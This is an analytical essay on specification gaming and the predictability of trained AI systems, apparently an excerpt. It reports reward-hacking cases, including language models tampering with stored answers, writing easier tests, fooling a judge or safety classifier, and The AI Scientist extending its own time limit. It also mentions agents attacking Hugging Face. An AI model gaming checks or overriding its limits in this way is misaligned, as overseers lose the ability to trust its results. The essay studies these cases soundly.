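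The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles for teams of agents, had faults in both its score and its environment. The score gave points for damage to enemy units, including damage to their shields. Some units regrow their shields, so the agents let the shields recover and then shot at them again instead of killing the units. In other early experiments, scores rose because the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they had control, where the game's built-in program took over and fought quite well. The designers fixed this by changing the environment so that the boundary worked differently. Dharna and colleagues point out that a penalty for leaving the area would have been a change to the score instead, so the line between the two kinds of fault is not sharp.

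### CoastRunners

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. The researchers assumed that the score "would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race", and they included the game in an internal set of racing-game tests.

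The trained boat didn't finish the race. It turned in a large circle in an isolated lagoon and kept knocking over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored about 20% higher than human players did on average, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally.

Could someone have predicted this? Here is an invented example with round numbers. Suppose that a boat racing properly earns 1,500 points a minute. In a side channel there are three targets worth 100 points each, which reappear in time for a boat that circles past them every ten seconds. Circling earns

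3 × 100 points × 6 circuits a minute = 1,800 points a minute,

which is 20% more than racing. A designer with a map of the targets and a stopwatch could work this out before any training.

The same arithmetic can show whether a proposed fix would work. If the race takes two minutes and the designer adds a 10,000-point bonus for finishing, a boat that finishes gets 3,000 + 10,000 = 13,000 points and stops. A circling boat passes that total after a little over seven minutes, so the bonus works only if each attempt ends before then.

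A more general test is whether an agent can gain points by travelling in a closed loop. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the target points in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, meaning extra points that guide an agent on the way to the real goal. It notes that such points can change which behaviour scores best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, each position on the course has a fixed value, and the boat earns only the change in value as it moves. A boat that goes from a position worth 100 to one worth 160, then to 220 and back to 100, earns 60 + 60 − 120 = 0, and every other closed loop also earns nothing. In CoastRunners a closed loop earned points each time round, and a designer could have checked for this without knowing about the lagoon.

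The calculation shows that circling scores higher, but not that training will discover it. Somebody also has to think of asking about loops, which is much easier in hindsight. But OpenAI describes an assumption that turned out to be false and mentions no attempt to check it. CoastRunners is therefore weak evidence that careful reasoning fails, since the researchers seem not to have tried it on this question.

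### Calculations nobody did

Many other cases are like this one. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red and encouraged it to explore by giving it points whenever the screen looked different enough from every screen it had stored. At first this worked, and the agent soon left the starting room. Then it stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and walking characters kept producing new screens. If a spot has five moving elements with four frames each, all out of step with one another, an agent standing still can see 4⁵ = 1,024 different screens. Whidden fixed the problem by raising the threshold for what counted as new. Researchers already called this the "noisy TV" problem, because a screen full of static keeps producing new images.

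In another experiment, people judged the behaviour directly by watching pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot hand and choosing the clip in which it came closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. The judges saw only a flat picture from one angle, which doesn't show depth. Anyone who thought about that could have predicted that the judges would sometimes mistake hovering for grasping, and that training would make hovering more common by rewarding it. The researchers then added visual cues to help people judge depth.

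Digital evolution has produced many of these cases. Lehman and colleagues describe Peter Krcah's attempt to breed simulated creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the results were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were towers that scored well without moving. So he changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some creatures, long poles with a heavy head, then scored almost ten times better than before. As they toppled head first, the foot of the pole swung high. A sketch on paper might have revealed both loopholes.

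Sometimes researchers had reasoned about the case and got it wrong. One team wanted a six-legged robot to learn as many ways of walking as possible, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They thought it could not walk without any of its feet touching the ground. In simulation, the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues described this case in 2018. In work published in 2024, Sumeet Batra and colleagues sorted the gaits of a simulated two-legged robot in a similar way. They also assumed that zero foot contact was impossible, although the 2018 paper had already described a counterexample. When they removed the rule that ended a trial if the robot fell, it dropped to the ground and pushed itself along with its hips.

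### Facts the designers didn't have

In other cases, more thought about the score would not have been enough, because the behaviour depended on something the designers didn't know.

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). Hiders scored a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker saw any of them. The seekers' score was the reverse. Hiders first learned to build shelters from boxes. Seekers then learned to climb in over ramps, and after that hiders learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the play area.

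The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after about 270 million more rounds, the seekers began climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and riding it to the shelter, a behaviour the researchers called surfing. Anyone who had stopped training at 200 million rounds would have believed the forecast was correct.

Baker and colleagues trace surfing to a movement rule in their own environment, though Dharna and colleagues attribute it to a bug in the physics simulator. Agents could push themselves along whether or not they were standing on the ground, and if they held the box beneath them, it moved too. Someone who had that rule in mind could have derived surfing from it in two steps, but it was one of a great many details, and nothing marked it as important. Krakovna and colleagues say that false assumptions in a task's design are often details that "simply never occurred to the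 designer". Hiders also learned to push ramps out through the walls of the play area by striking a corner at the right angle. Foreseeing that would have required detailed knowledge of how the simulator handled contact between objects.

Some exploits depended on facts that were harder still to come by:

- In 1997 Robert Feldt used digital evolution to design a brake for aircraft landing on a carrier. It produced almost perfect solutions suspiciously quickly. They applied a force so enormous that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, which the program scored as a perfectly gentle stop.
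- A team in Freiburg evolved a player for the arcade game Q\*bert. After one particular sequence of actions, the game stopped moving on to the next level and poured out points, which raised the record from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Even the original developers, who had worked on a different version of the game, had not known of the bug.
- Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve a circuit that would produce a steady 25,000 cycles a second without the capacitors that normally set the beat. One result scored almost perfectly because it was a radio receiver. It picked up signals from computers nearby, and these looked steady during the two thousandths of a second in which the test measured them.

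Each of these teams could still have made a less specific forecast. Feldt could not have predicted the overflow without studying the simulator's arithmetic, but he expected the problem to take many generations, so he became suspicious when it didn't.

One group on a project may also know a fact that another group lacks. When researchers trained a neural network to control the hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor in Switzerland, it stabilised the gas partly with magnetic coils meant for another purpose. The reactor's physicists knew that using the coils this way put a lot of strain on the machine, but nobody had included this in the score. The physicists asked the researchers not to do it again.

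Mario Krenn's program for designing quantum optics experiments surprised him without exploiting a flaw, because his explicit reasoning rested on incomplete knowledge. Krenn gave it two crystals, each of which could emit a pair of photons linked in three possible ways. He calculated that the most complex combined state could have no more than 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later, the program had found a state with ten. It had arranged the equipment so that all the photons came from one crystal or all from the other, with nothing to determine which, and this added another possibility. The technique dated from the early 1990s, but Krenn had never come across it. His multiplication was correct, but he had wrongly assumed that each crystal would always contribute one pair.

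### Explanations still lacking

In a few cases, even the people who studied the result afterwards could not fully explain it. The classic example comes from *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, in which Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used digital evolution to find a circuit that could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. He used a chip whose internal connections can be rearranged, and scored each candidate by measuring its performance on the real chip. After 5,000 generations, he had a circuit that did the task perfectly with an array of only a hundred cells.

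According to Lehman and colleagues, Thompson had hoped the circuit would succeed, but he was surprised by how it worked. When he switched off cells that had no connection to the main circuit, expecting no effect, performance got worse. The circuit also worked only at the laboratory's temperatures and relied on manufacturing quirks of that one chip. The usual explanation is some subtle electromagnetic influence between neighbouring cells, but this identifies only the general type of cause, not what each cell contributed. An engineer could not have predicted what the circuit would do even from a complete wiring diagram, because the diagram leaves out the physics that the circuit used.

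A more recent example comes from a training method called PAIRED. To produce tasks that are hard but possible, one program sets challenges for two agents and scores points when the first does much better than the second. Michael Dennis and colleagues tried it on a simulated robot, with the challenger pushing on the robot's joints. The challenger seemed to distinguish between the agents, and it pushed noticeably harder on the second. The researchers never fully worked out how it did this. One possibility is that the agents had begun to move differently, so that the robot's position revealed which one was controlling it.

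But the scoring rule makes this kind of behaviour easy to predict. The challenger and the first agent both gain from a bigger gap, so anything that lets the challenger favour its partner will raise both their scores. Someone could have predicted the favouritism without knowing how it would come about, just as the teacher of Turing's learning machine knows what the training favours without knowing what is going on inside.

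### The two collections

Most of these stories come from two collections. Lehman and colleagues asked for examples on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers, received 90 submissions and chose 32 as "greatest hits". They sorted these into four groups: scores that failed to capture what the experimenter wanted, exploits of bugs, legitimate solutions better than anyone expected, and results that resembled living things. They write that the first group is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples of reward exploitation by 2020 from earlier lists and other researchers' contributions.

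Dharna and colleagues wrote their collection as a sequel that covers machine learning more widely. Its 26 anecdotes represent the work of more than 100 researchers, and 16 of the anecdotes were new accounts by the scientists involved. It covers game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, language models, scientific discovery and the two kinds of exploit. It mostly leaves out tests staged to see whether a model would misbehave, because its subject is surprises that came up while people were working on something else.

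Lehman and colleagues, who collected these anecdotes, explain the surprise partly by a result of Turing's, which they say shows that nobody can predict the outcome of many programs without running them. This overstates his result on the halting problem, which doesn't rule out predicting Krcah's toppling poles from a sketch. Their practical conclusions are more careful. They think the anecdotes illustrate how hard it is to anticipate the behaviour a given score will encourage. They also report that experienced researchers develop better intuitions, though even they still get comical results when they start on a new simulation. If skill improves predictions, some of the surprise was due to inexperience.

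Dharna and colleagues write that unexpected behaviour is commonplace, that "AI will likely continue to surprise us", and that retraining a system after each exploit cannot reliably prevent the next one. They describe the systems' solutions as unpredictable. Yet they say that most experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions, and they advise designers not to trust a new reward function even after extensive testing. These are predictions about the kind of behaviour, though not the exact output. Anyone can follow the reasoning behind them, which is that a score omits some of what its designer wants and training searches hard for whatever raises the score.

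### Language models

Older agents knew nothing about the world outside their task. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, but the recent cases collected by Dharna and colleagues suggest that they can still misunderstand what a task is for or fail to stick to that purpose.

Several cases involve one model judging another's work. In a system for writing varied programming puzzles, one language model wrote each puzzle and a second labelled the skills it required. The first began adding comments that described simple code as requiring impressive, unrelated skills, and the second copied these descriptions into its labels. The researchers solved this by hiding the comments from the labeller. In another project, an automated search looked for prompts that would make a model give unsafe answers, and a classifier scored the answers. Many of the winning prompts instead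 confused the classifier into marking harmless answers as unsafe.

In an earlier case, a team at OpenAI trained a language model to write text that another model would rate as positive in mood, and they trained it too far. The model steered every story to a wedding party, however the story began. Paul Christiano, who led the work, later suggested that a weak rating model is probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding is the highest-scoring way to continue almost any story. Before the training, someone could have predicted that the text would drift toward whatever the rating model scored highest. To predict weddings in particular, they would have had to test the rating model on many kinds of story, which nobody seems to have done.

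When models write and run code, the program that scores them becomes part of the environment. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which uses a language model to search for mathematical constructions, sometimes produced programs that tampered with the stored answer they were supposed to match. The AI Scientist, an automated research system, had two hours for each experiment. When one experiment ran out of time, the system changed the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster. Its developers say such attempts were easy to spot and block.

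### Expecting an exploit without knowing which

In all these cases, researchers now routinely expect some exploit to appear, but the particular exploit usually still surprises them. Both things happened in the hide-and-seek project. In early versions the play area had no edge, and the hiders learned to grab a wall and run away backwards behind it forever. The researchers then walled off the area and added a penalty for going too far outside, presumably in case the agents got past the walls. They were guarding against an exploit they could not describe, and they still did not foresee surfing.

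Critics answer that such a forecast is too general to count as a prediction. "Something will go wrong with your score" applies to almost every project. A designer can't use it to identify a particular flaw to fix, and no outcome would clearly refute it, because an exploit might always turn up later. If human-legible reasoning can produce only forecasts like this, they barely weaken the case that these machines are unpredictable.

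The criticism is right about the bare warning, but designers can do more with it than critics acknowledge. A designer who expects exploits will watch recordings of the behaviour instead of trusting the score, as Lehman and colleagues recommend, and will look for ways to cheat before training starts. Designers can also use the known cases to make the warning more specific, by checking whether any loop or standing still earns points and whether the judge sees everything that matters. Naming one exploit often helps less than the critics assume. When physicists used digital evolution to search for stable arrangements of carbon atoms, the best result put all the atoms at the same point. They corrected their model to forbid this, but the next result broke a different law of physics, so hearing about the first problem in advance would not have prevented the second.

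Forecasts can be much more exact for loopholes that people already know about. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In one version, a model could earn full marks by writing its own, easier test. In the other, it could write code that returned the answers to the examples it had seen. They then tried to forecast the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts were exploits, which they defined as the onset of exploitation.

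In their experiments, models that exploited more at the start often did not reach this point sooner, contrary to a plausible guess. So they built a simulator that tracks the chances of a correct answer, an exploit or some other failure on each problem, and learns from past training runs how these chances change. They fitted it to ten runs of a small model, then forecast eight training plans for a model more than six times larger. Its estimate of the typical onset was off by 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of the same plan were off by 23.5%, because runs vary a good deal and five is a small sample.

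The simulator extrapolates from past runs, so its success doesn't show that people can predict the onset by reasoning. But some of the patterns Deng and colleagues report are easy to reason about. Exploitation can take over sooner when the model makes more attempts at each problem, because training can only reinforce an exploit that has occurred. If 1% of attempts are exploits, the chance of at least one is about 15% in sixteen attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁶) and about 47% in sixty-four (1 − 0.99⁶⁴). Putting the easy problems first also made the onset earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems together at the end, where correct answers are rare and compete little with exploits. They used the simulator to help choose four orderings of the problems, and in real training the onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orderings.

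All of this concerned when a known loophole would take over. Deng and colleagues accept that designers can't count on finding every loophole beforehand, and cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The fact that earlier agents did not exploit a scoring rule is also weak evidence that more capable ones won't. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four environments with flawed scoring rules and found that more capable agents often exploited the flaws more, earning higher scores while doing worse at the real task. In some cases the shift was abrupt once capability passed a threshold.

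In the game NetHack, one standard task is to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, and earlier methods had often failed at it. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent with the help of a language model's judgments of what looked like progress, and the scoring program counted it as successful 40% of the time. The agent had stayed on the first level and eaten a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations that make every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance at random. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program counted that as reaching it. No earlier agent tested on the task had done this. But the effect of the mold was part of the game and the scoring program checked only appearances, so someone who knew both facts could have predicted the trick without training an agent.

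## What a collection of surprising episodes can prove

Dharna and colleagues conclude from their 26 stories that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. Lehman and colleagues had earlier written that the diversity of their own 32 stories highlights how "common and widespread" surprises are in digital evolution. Tapson's inference needs a claim like this, because one strange move or boat race is weak evidence about machines in general unless such cases are typical. But nobody can work out how common surprises are from a list of them without also knowing how often nothing surprising happened.

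### The runs behind the stories

Suppose that researchers carry out 100,000 training runs. If 0.1% of the runs surprise them, they have 100 stories to tell. If 10% do, they have 10,000. An editor who wants 26 good stories can easily find them in either case. The number of published stories is

runs × share of runs that surprise someone × share of surprises that reach print,

and readers see only the product. In the example, 26 published stories could be 26% of all the surprises or 0.26% of them. Editors also choose the size of a collection. Lehman and colleagues picked their stories from 90 submissions, and might have published about as many if they had received 900.

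A researcher's own experience can mislead in the same way. Someone who does 1,000 runs, each with a 0.1% chance of a surprise, has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of seeing at least one. So most researchers who do that many runs could have a good story about something that happens once in a thousand runs. This calculation assumes the runs are independent, but they often aren't, because repeated runs of one setup tend to find the same exploit. It may be better to count projects, and the rate of surprises per project could be much higher than the rate per run.

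Selection also hides surprises. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers usually treat a surprise as an obstacle, so they fix the bug or change the experiment, and the story spreads only by word of mouth. A rate of surprises estimated from ordinary research papers would probably be too low, and one estimated from the collections would be far too high.

Some conclusions don't depend on how often surprises occur. One genuine case proves that a behaviour is possible. For example, a robot that walked on its elbows disproved the assumption that a robot can't walk without its feet touching the ground. One surprise also disproves any designer's claim to foresee everything a system will do. An engineer who has to rule out a dangerous behaviour may only need to know that it is possible.

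A story can also support a general expectation if its explanation applies elsewhere. The CoastRunners boat circled because points reappeared and a loop collected them faster than finishing the race did, so other agents will probably circle under the same conditions. This is a good reason to expect more exploits, even without counting cases. But it is also human-legible reasoning about what machines will do, so anyone who generalises from the stories in this way can't also maintain that such reasoning is bad at predicting kinds of machine behaviour.

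### How often a good forecaster is surprised

Suppose a designer lists 200 unrelated things a system might do and gives each a 1% chance. If the designer is well calibrated, about two will happen on average, and the chance that none will is 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%. One surprise is therefore no evidence that the designer is poorly calibrated. Eight would be strong evidence, since a calibrated forecaster would see eight or more only about once in a thousand lists. This calculation assumes the outcomes are unrelated, but if the designer is wrong about the scoring rule, several "unlikely" outcomes could happen together.

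Small probabilities also add up within a single forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives 300 points on a Go board a 1 in 10,000 chance each of being a player's next move. Together these points have a 3% chance, so if the forecaster is calibrated, a move with 13.3 bits of surprisal, the same as Move 37, should come up about once every 33 turns. Quoting only the probability of the move that was played leaves out the other 299, which would have been just as surprising.

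Events that people consider unlikely often happen more frequently than they expect. The psychologist Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes a study he ran with Ruth Beyth. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao. More of the events that people had judged extremely unlikely or impossible took place than their estimates implied.

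That study involved no machines. If events that designers gave a 1% chance happened 5% of the time, this might only show that people misjudge small probabilities. To show that machines are especially hard to predict, we would also need to compare these forecasts with the same people's forecasts about other things.

### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

The collections contain almost no probabilities stated beforehand, so readers have to judge afterwards how predictable each episode was. Fischhoff's experiments measured how knowing the outcome affects such judgments.

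In the first experiment, students in Israel read a description of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The description was about 150 words long and came with four possible outcomes. One group gave each outcome a probability. Four other groups read the same description with an extra sentence saying which outcome had happened. Each of these groups was told a different outcome, so three of the four received false information.

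English-speaking students told no outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Students falsely told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those told no outcome. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, with four outcomes in each. Reporting an outcome raised its average probability in all 24 cases, by a mean of 10.8 percentage points, and roughly doubled its odds. The odds tended to rise more for outcomes that had seemed less likely beforehand. False reports also raised the probabilities, so the students can't simply have been recognising signs of what really happened.

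The outcome students read about also affected which facts they thought mattered. The description mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read of a British victory rated this the most relevant fact, while those who read of a Gurkha victory thought it fairly unimportant. Something similar probably happens with stories about machines. People who retell the CoastRunners story mention the reappearing targets almost at once, but before training these were one of the game's many features.

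In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students an outcome but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't been told it did. In a third, he asked students to guess the answers of other students who hadn't known the outcome. Those who had been told an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who hadn't. So the students overestimated what others could have foreseen almost as much as what they could have foreseen themselves.

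Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of only 0.12. The other failure may not be independent of theirs, because the two summaries report the result in almost the same words.

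The wider evidence for hindsight bias is better. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that later studies found it in many experimental and real-world settings, and that researchers have implicated it in problems from patent evaluation to safety engineering. Chen and colleagues also replicated a 1977 study by Slovic and Fischhoff, testing 608 people and finding a difference of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. The bias is probably real, but its size in any particular case is uncertain.

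### Hindsight and the designers' reports

Hindsight bias makes exploits look more obvious than they were. A reader who knows that the CoastRunners boat went in circles can work out in a minute that circling earns a high score, and will easily conclude that the researchers should have done so too. The calculation was just as valid beforehand, but the reader will overestimate how likely anyone was to try it among the hundreds they could have tried.

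For the same reason, readers can easily dismiss a designer's report of surprise or treat it as an admission of carelessness. Lehman and colleagues expected this, so they warn readers about hindsight bias, ask them to give the experimenters some leeway, and argue that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. The warning may not help much, because *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct how things looked beforehand might reduce it.

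The argument about experimenters is more convincing, because only they knew directly what they expected. Hindsight should also make them understate their surprise. Two weeks to six months after the trips, Fischhoff and Beyth asked the people in the Nixon study to recall their own forecasts. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A designer who made the same mistake would remember an exploit as less surprising than it was. But people who answer a call for surprising anecdotes have a reason to leave out any suspicions they had, because a half-expected exploit makes a poorer story.

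So the reports are fairly good evidence that the designers were surprised, but Tapson's inference also requires that the designers had reasoned as well as the available knowledge allowed. Experimenters have no special authority on how well they reasoned, and few discuss it as frankly as Turing did when he called his own calculations slipshod.

Hindsight bias may lead a critic who knows the outcome to exaggerate how obvious it was, but the critic may still be right that an ordinary check by the designers would have found the problem.

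### When an unlikely event needs explaining

Philosophers disagree about what makes an event surprising, and their dispute helps show what a surprise can be evidence of. In *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?*, Baras (2019) starts with two dice, each thrown ten times. One lands 1642346124 and the other 5555555555. If the dice are fair, each sequence has a chance of 1 in 60,466,176, or 25.8 bits of surprisal, but only the fives make anyone suspicious.

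Paul Horwich proposed an explanation in 1982. He argued that low probability is necessary for surprise but not sufficient. A surprising event must also make the assumptions under which it seemed improbable much less credible, typically because some rival view, unlikely at first, would have made the event probable. Suppose that one die in 10,000 always lands on five. After ten fives in a row, the odds that this is such a die are about

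(1/10,000) ÷ (1/60,466,176) ≈ 6,000 to 1.

No rival that anyone takes seriously predicts 1642346124.

Baras finds two accounts in Horwich's proposal and rejects both. On one account, an event calls for explanation because it casts doubt on background beliefs. Baras thinks this is backwards, since we doubt that a die is fair after ten fives because that result calls for explanation.

On the other account, an event calls for explanation because some rival hypothesis would make it probable. Baras asks which rivals count. The sequence 3535353535 seems to need explaining as much as the fives do, and the rival might be a magician who controls the die and likes that pattern. But another magician might like 1642346124, so every sequence would call for explanation. Counting only reasonably probable rivals avoids this problem. But then Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, already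 explains why the rival gains support, and the idea of a striking event adds nothing to the explanation.

This last criticism matters to philosophers who want strikingness to be an independent reason for belief, but much less to someone investigating a machine. After a surprise, the investigator can still use Horwich's idea as practical advice and ask which assumption made the outcome look improbable, and what else would have made it likely.

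Harker (2012), in *A Surprise for Horwich*, also argues that Horwich's definition misses important features of surprises. As Baras presents the objection, ten fives would astonish us even more if an infallible source had guaranteed that the die was fair, although no rival explanation would be left. Baras replies that astonishing people and calling for explanation are different things. A lottery winner is astonished but has no reason to suspect anything but luck. After a coin has landed heads a thousand times, another head astonishes nobody, but the run still needs an explanation. Likewise, a designer's astonishment doesn't prove that they misunderstood the system, and people can get used to machine behaviour that nobody has explained.

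In *What Makes Something Surprising?*, Baras and Na'aman later proposed a different account of when surprise is fitting. The person must not have expected the fact, must have had no good reason to expect it, and must find it significant. On your birthday, you might see your friends' bicycles outside your building, draw no conclusion and be amazed by the party upstairs. On their account, your surprise isn't fitting, because you had good reason to expect the party. Turing's surprise at his voltages seems unfitting for the same reason.

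Their account also covers facts that could not have been otherwise. The decimal expansion of 1/89 begins 0.011235, and you can produce all of it by adding the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each shifted one place further to the right. This has probability 1 but still surprises people who learn it. The output of a program without random inputs, such as Lovelace's program for the Bernoulli numbers, also has probability 1 and can still surprise people.

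People are also more likely to retell an unpredicted fact if it matters to them or makes them laugh. Nobody predicts the exact values of the billions of numbers in a trained network, but people don't tell stories about that failure. A burning boat going round in circles gets retold because it is entertaining, however much or little it shows about prediction.

### Finding the assumption that failed

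A forecast of how a trained machine will behave depends on beliefs about what earns a high score, what is possible in its environment, and how it learns and chooses. A surprise can be evidence against any of these beliefs.

An example from Dharna and colleagues involves a mistake about the goal. CycleGAN, an image-translation method, learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and the maps back into photographs. It scored well if the restored photograph matched the original. In one case it restored black dots on a white roof, although the map showed plain grey there. It had encoded the details in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see.

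One program was scored on how closely it could restore photographs from the maps it had made of them. Its designers intended it to learn what the images mean, for example that a cluster of pixels is a building. But many different photographs have the same simplified map, so no program could restore every photograph exactly unless its maps carried extra information. Someone who compared the scoring rule with what an ordinary map contains could have predicted that a high-scoring program would hide information, though not how.

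The bug in Q\*bert was in the environment, so a human player who found it could have collected the same points and would have surprised the same people. Mistaken expectations of this kind are little evidence about machines in particular.

A 2018 experiment with a learning method called LOLA is a more likely case of researchers misjudging the machine. Foerster and colleagues used a repeated game in which two players each choose to cooperate or betray in every round. Betrayal scores higher in any single round, and agents trained independently always betrayed. LOLA agents take into account how their actions will change what the opponent learns. To the researchers' surprise, these agents learned tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating at first and betraying only after the other player does. The game's rules and scores are simple, so the researchers had probably misjudged the learning method rather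 than the game. Even so, tit-for-tat was already famous, and a game theorist who knew how LOLA worked might have guessed that the agents would learn it.

Surprising behaviour often requires several conditions to combine. Dharna and colleagues point out that the Pokémon agent got stuck watching flowers and water only because it earned points for novelty, the scenery was animated and the agent saw raw pixels. But the designer didn't necessarily misunderstand every condition that helped to cause the behaviour. Whidden had built the agent to compare images of the screen, so he probably misjudged how much the animated scenery would change those images.

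This distinction may make no practical difference to someone deciding whether to switch a system on. If the environment always contains details that designers don't know, their forecasts will keep failing, whichever belief was wrong. But the distinction matters for Tapson's conclusion, which is about machines. Designers can correct ignorance of a simulator by studying it, and the same ignorance would spoil their forecasts of a human player. A surprise therefore supports the conclusion only if people would still have been surprised after getting the goal and the environment right.

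### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, people would write down their forecasts before the result is known, with probabilities and at a stated level of detail. They would also give a probability to "something not on this list", so that an exploit nobody thought of still has a surprisal. Someone else would decide whether each forecast came true, using rules fixed in advance, because a forecast like "it will exploit the score somehow" can fit almost any outcome.

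The organisers would also have to choose the cases before seeing the results and count the unsurprising ones. A sample of 100 runs, chosen at random from a large and varied set, could then distinguish a surprise rate of 10% from one of 0.1%, which no collection of stories can do. The higher rate would produce about ten surprises, while the lower would usually produce none (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%).

The forecasters need enough time and information. They should have the scoring rule, the code for the environment, a description of the learning method and the results of earlier systems. They shouldn't run the machine, since the test is of their reasoning. It would help to give some forecasters only a summary and ten minutes, and others the full material and a week. If those with a week did much better, haste and missing facts would explain many ordinary surprises. If they still did badly, and no better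 than people who just extended past trends, this would be real evidence that machines are hard to predict from human-legible reasoning.

Asking people to list possible exploits makes them look for some, which busy designers may not do. The test would therefore underestimate how often designers are surprised in everyday work, but it would measure what careful reasoning can achieve, and Tapson's conclusion depends on that.

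## Language models: predictions made before the result was known

Language model researchers have often written down forecasts before seeing the results, which is the first requirement of a fair test. None of their forecasting exercises meets every requirement, and many of the most accurate forecasts extend a curve without reasoning about why the model behaves as it does.

### Predictable error and unpredictable abilities

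The easiest thing to predict about a language model is its average error on text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. At each point in a long text, the model gives a probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next, such as "chocolate" after "I really like". The average error is the mean of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. Developers call it the loss, or log-perplexity. It is the model's average surprisal, in units 1.44 times as large as bits. A model that always gave the right token a 1 in 8 chance would have a loss of 2.08, or 3 bits.

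Deep Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that loss falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and size, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. Their clearest example is three-digit addition by GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion adjustable numbers got less than 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full version, with 175 billion, got 80%. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have had little reason to expect the full version's score.

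OpenAI tried to forecast both kinds of quantity for GPT-4, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). For the loss, it fitted the scaling law

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is the computing power used in training, b is negative, and c is a floor that no amount of computing removes. It fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results from it. The forecast was very accurate.

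OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. It set aside the 15 hardest, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It reports that the forecast was very accurate for one group and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems. This was a real forecast of an ability, though OpenAI chose which of its forecasts to publish.

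The same report gives results for a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of whether it paid off. Larger models had been doing worse at this than smaller ones, but GPT-4 got almost everything right. Anyone who extended the earlier trend would have predicted a further decline.

Jason Wei and colleagues had called such jumps "emergent" in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps come from the scoring. For example, if a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right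 with probability p⁵. If only fully correct answers count, the score rises from 8% to 33% to 77% as p rises from 60% to 80% to 95%. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

Their critics reply that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. That's true, but a forecaster who measures p on small models can still raise it to the fifth power, a calculation anyone can follow. Choosing the right smooth measure in advance is harder. Schaeffer and colleagues found theirs after the jumps had become famous, and in a 2024 paper they explained that multiple-choice scores remain difficult to forecast because they depend on how much probability the model gives to each wrong option as well as to the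 right one.

### The loss trend breaks in 2026

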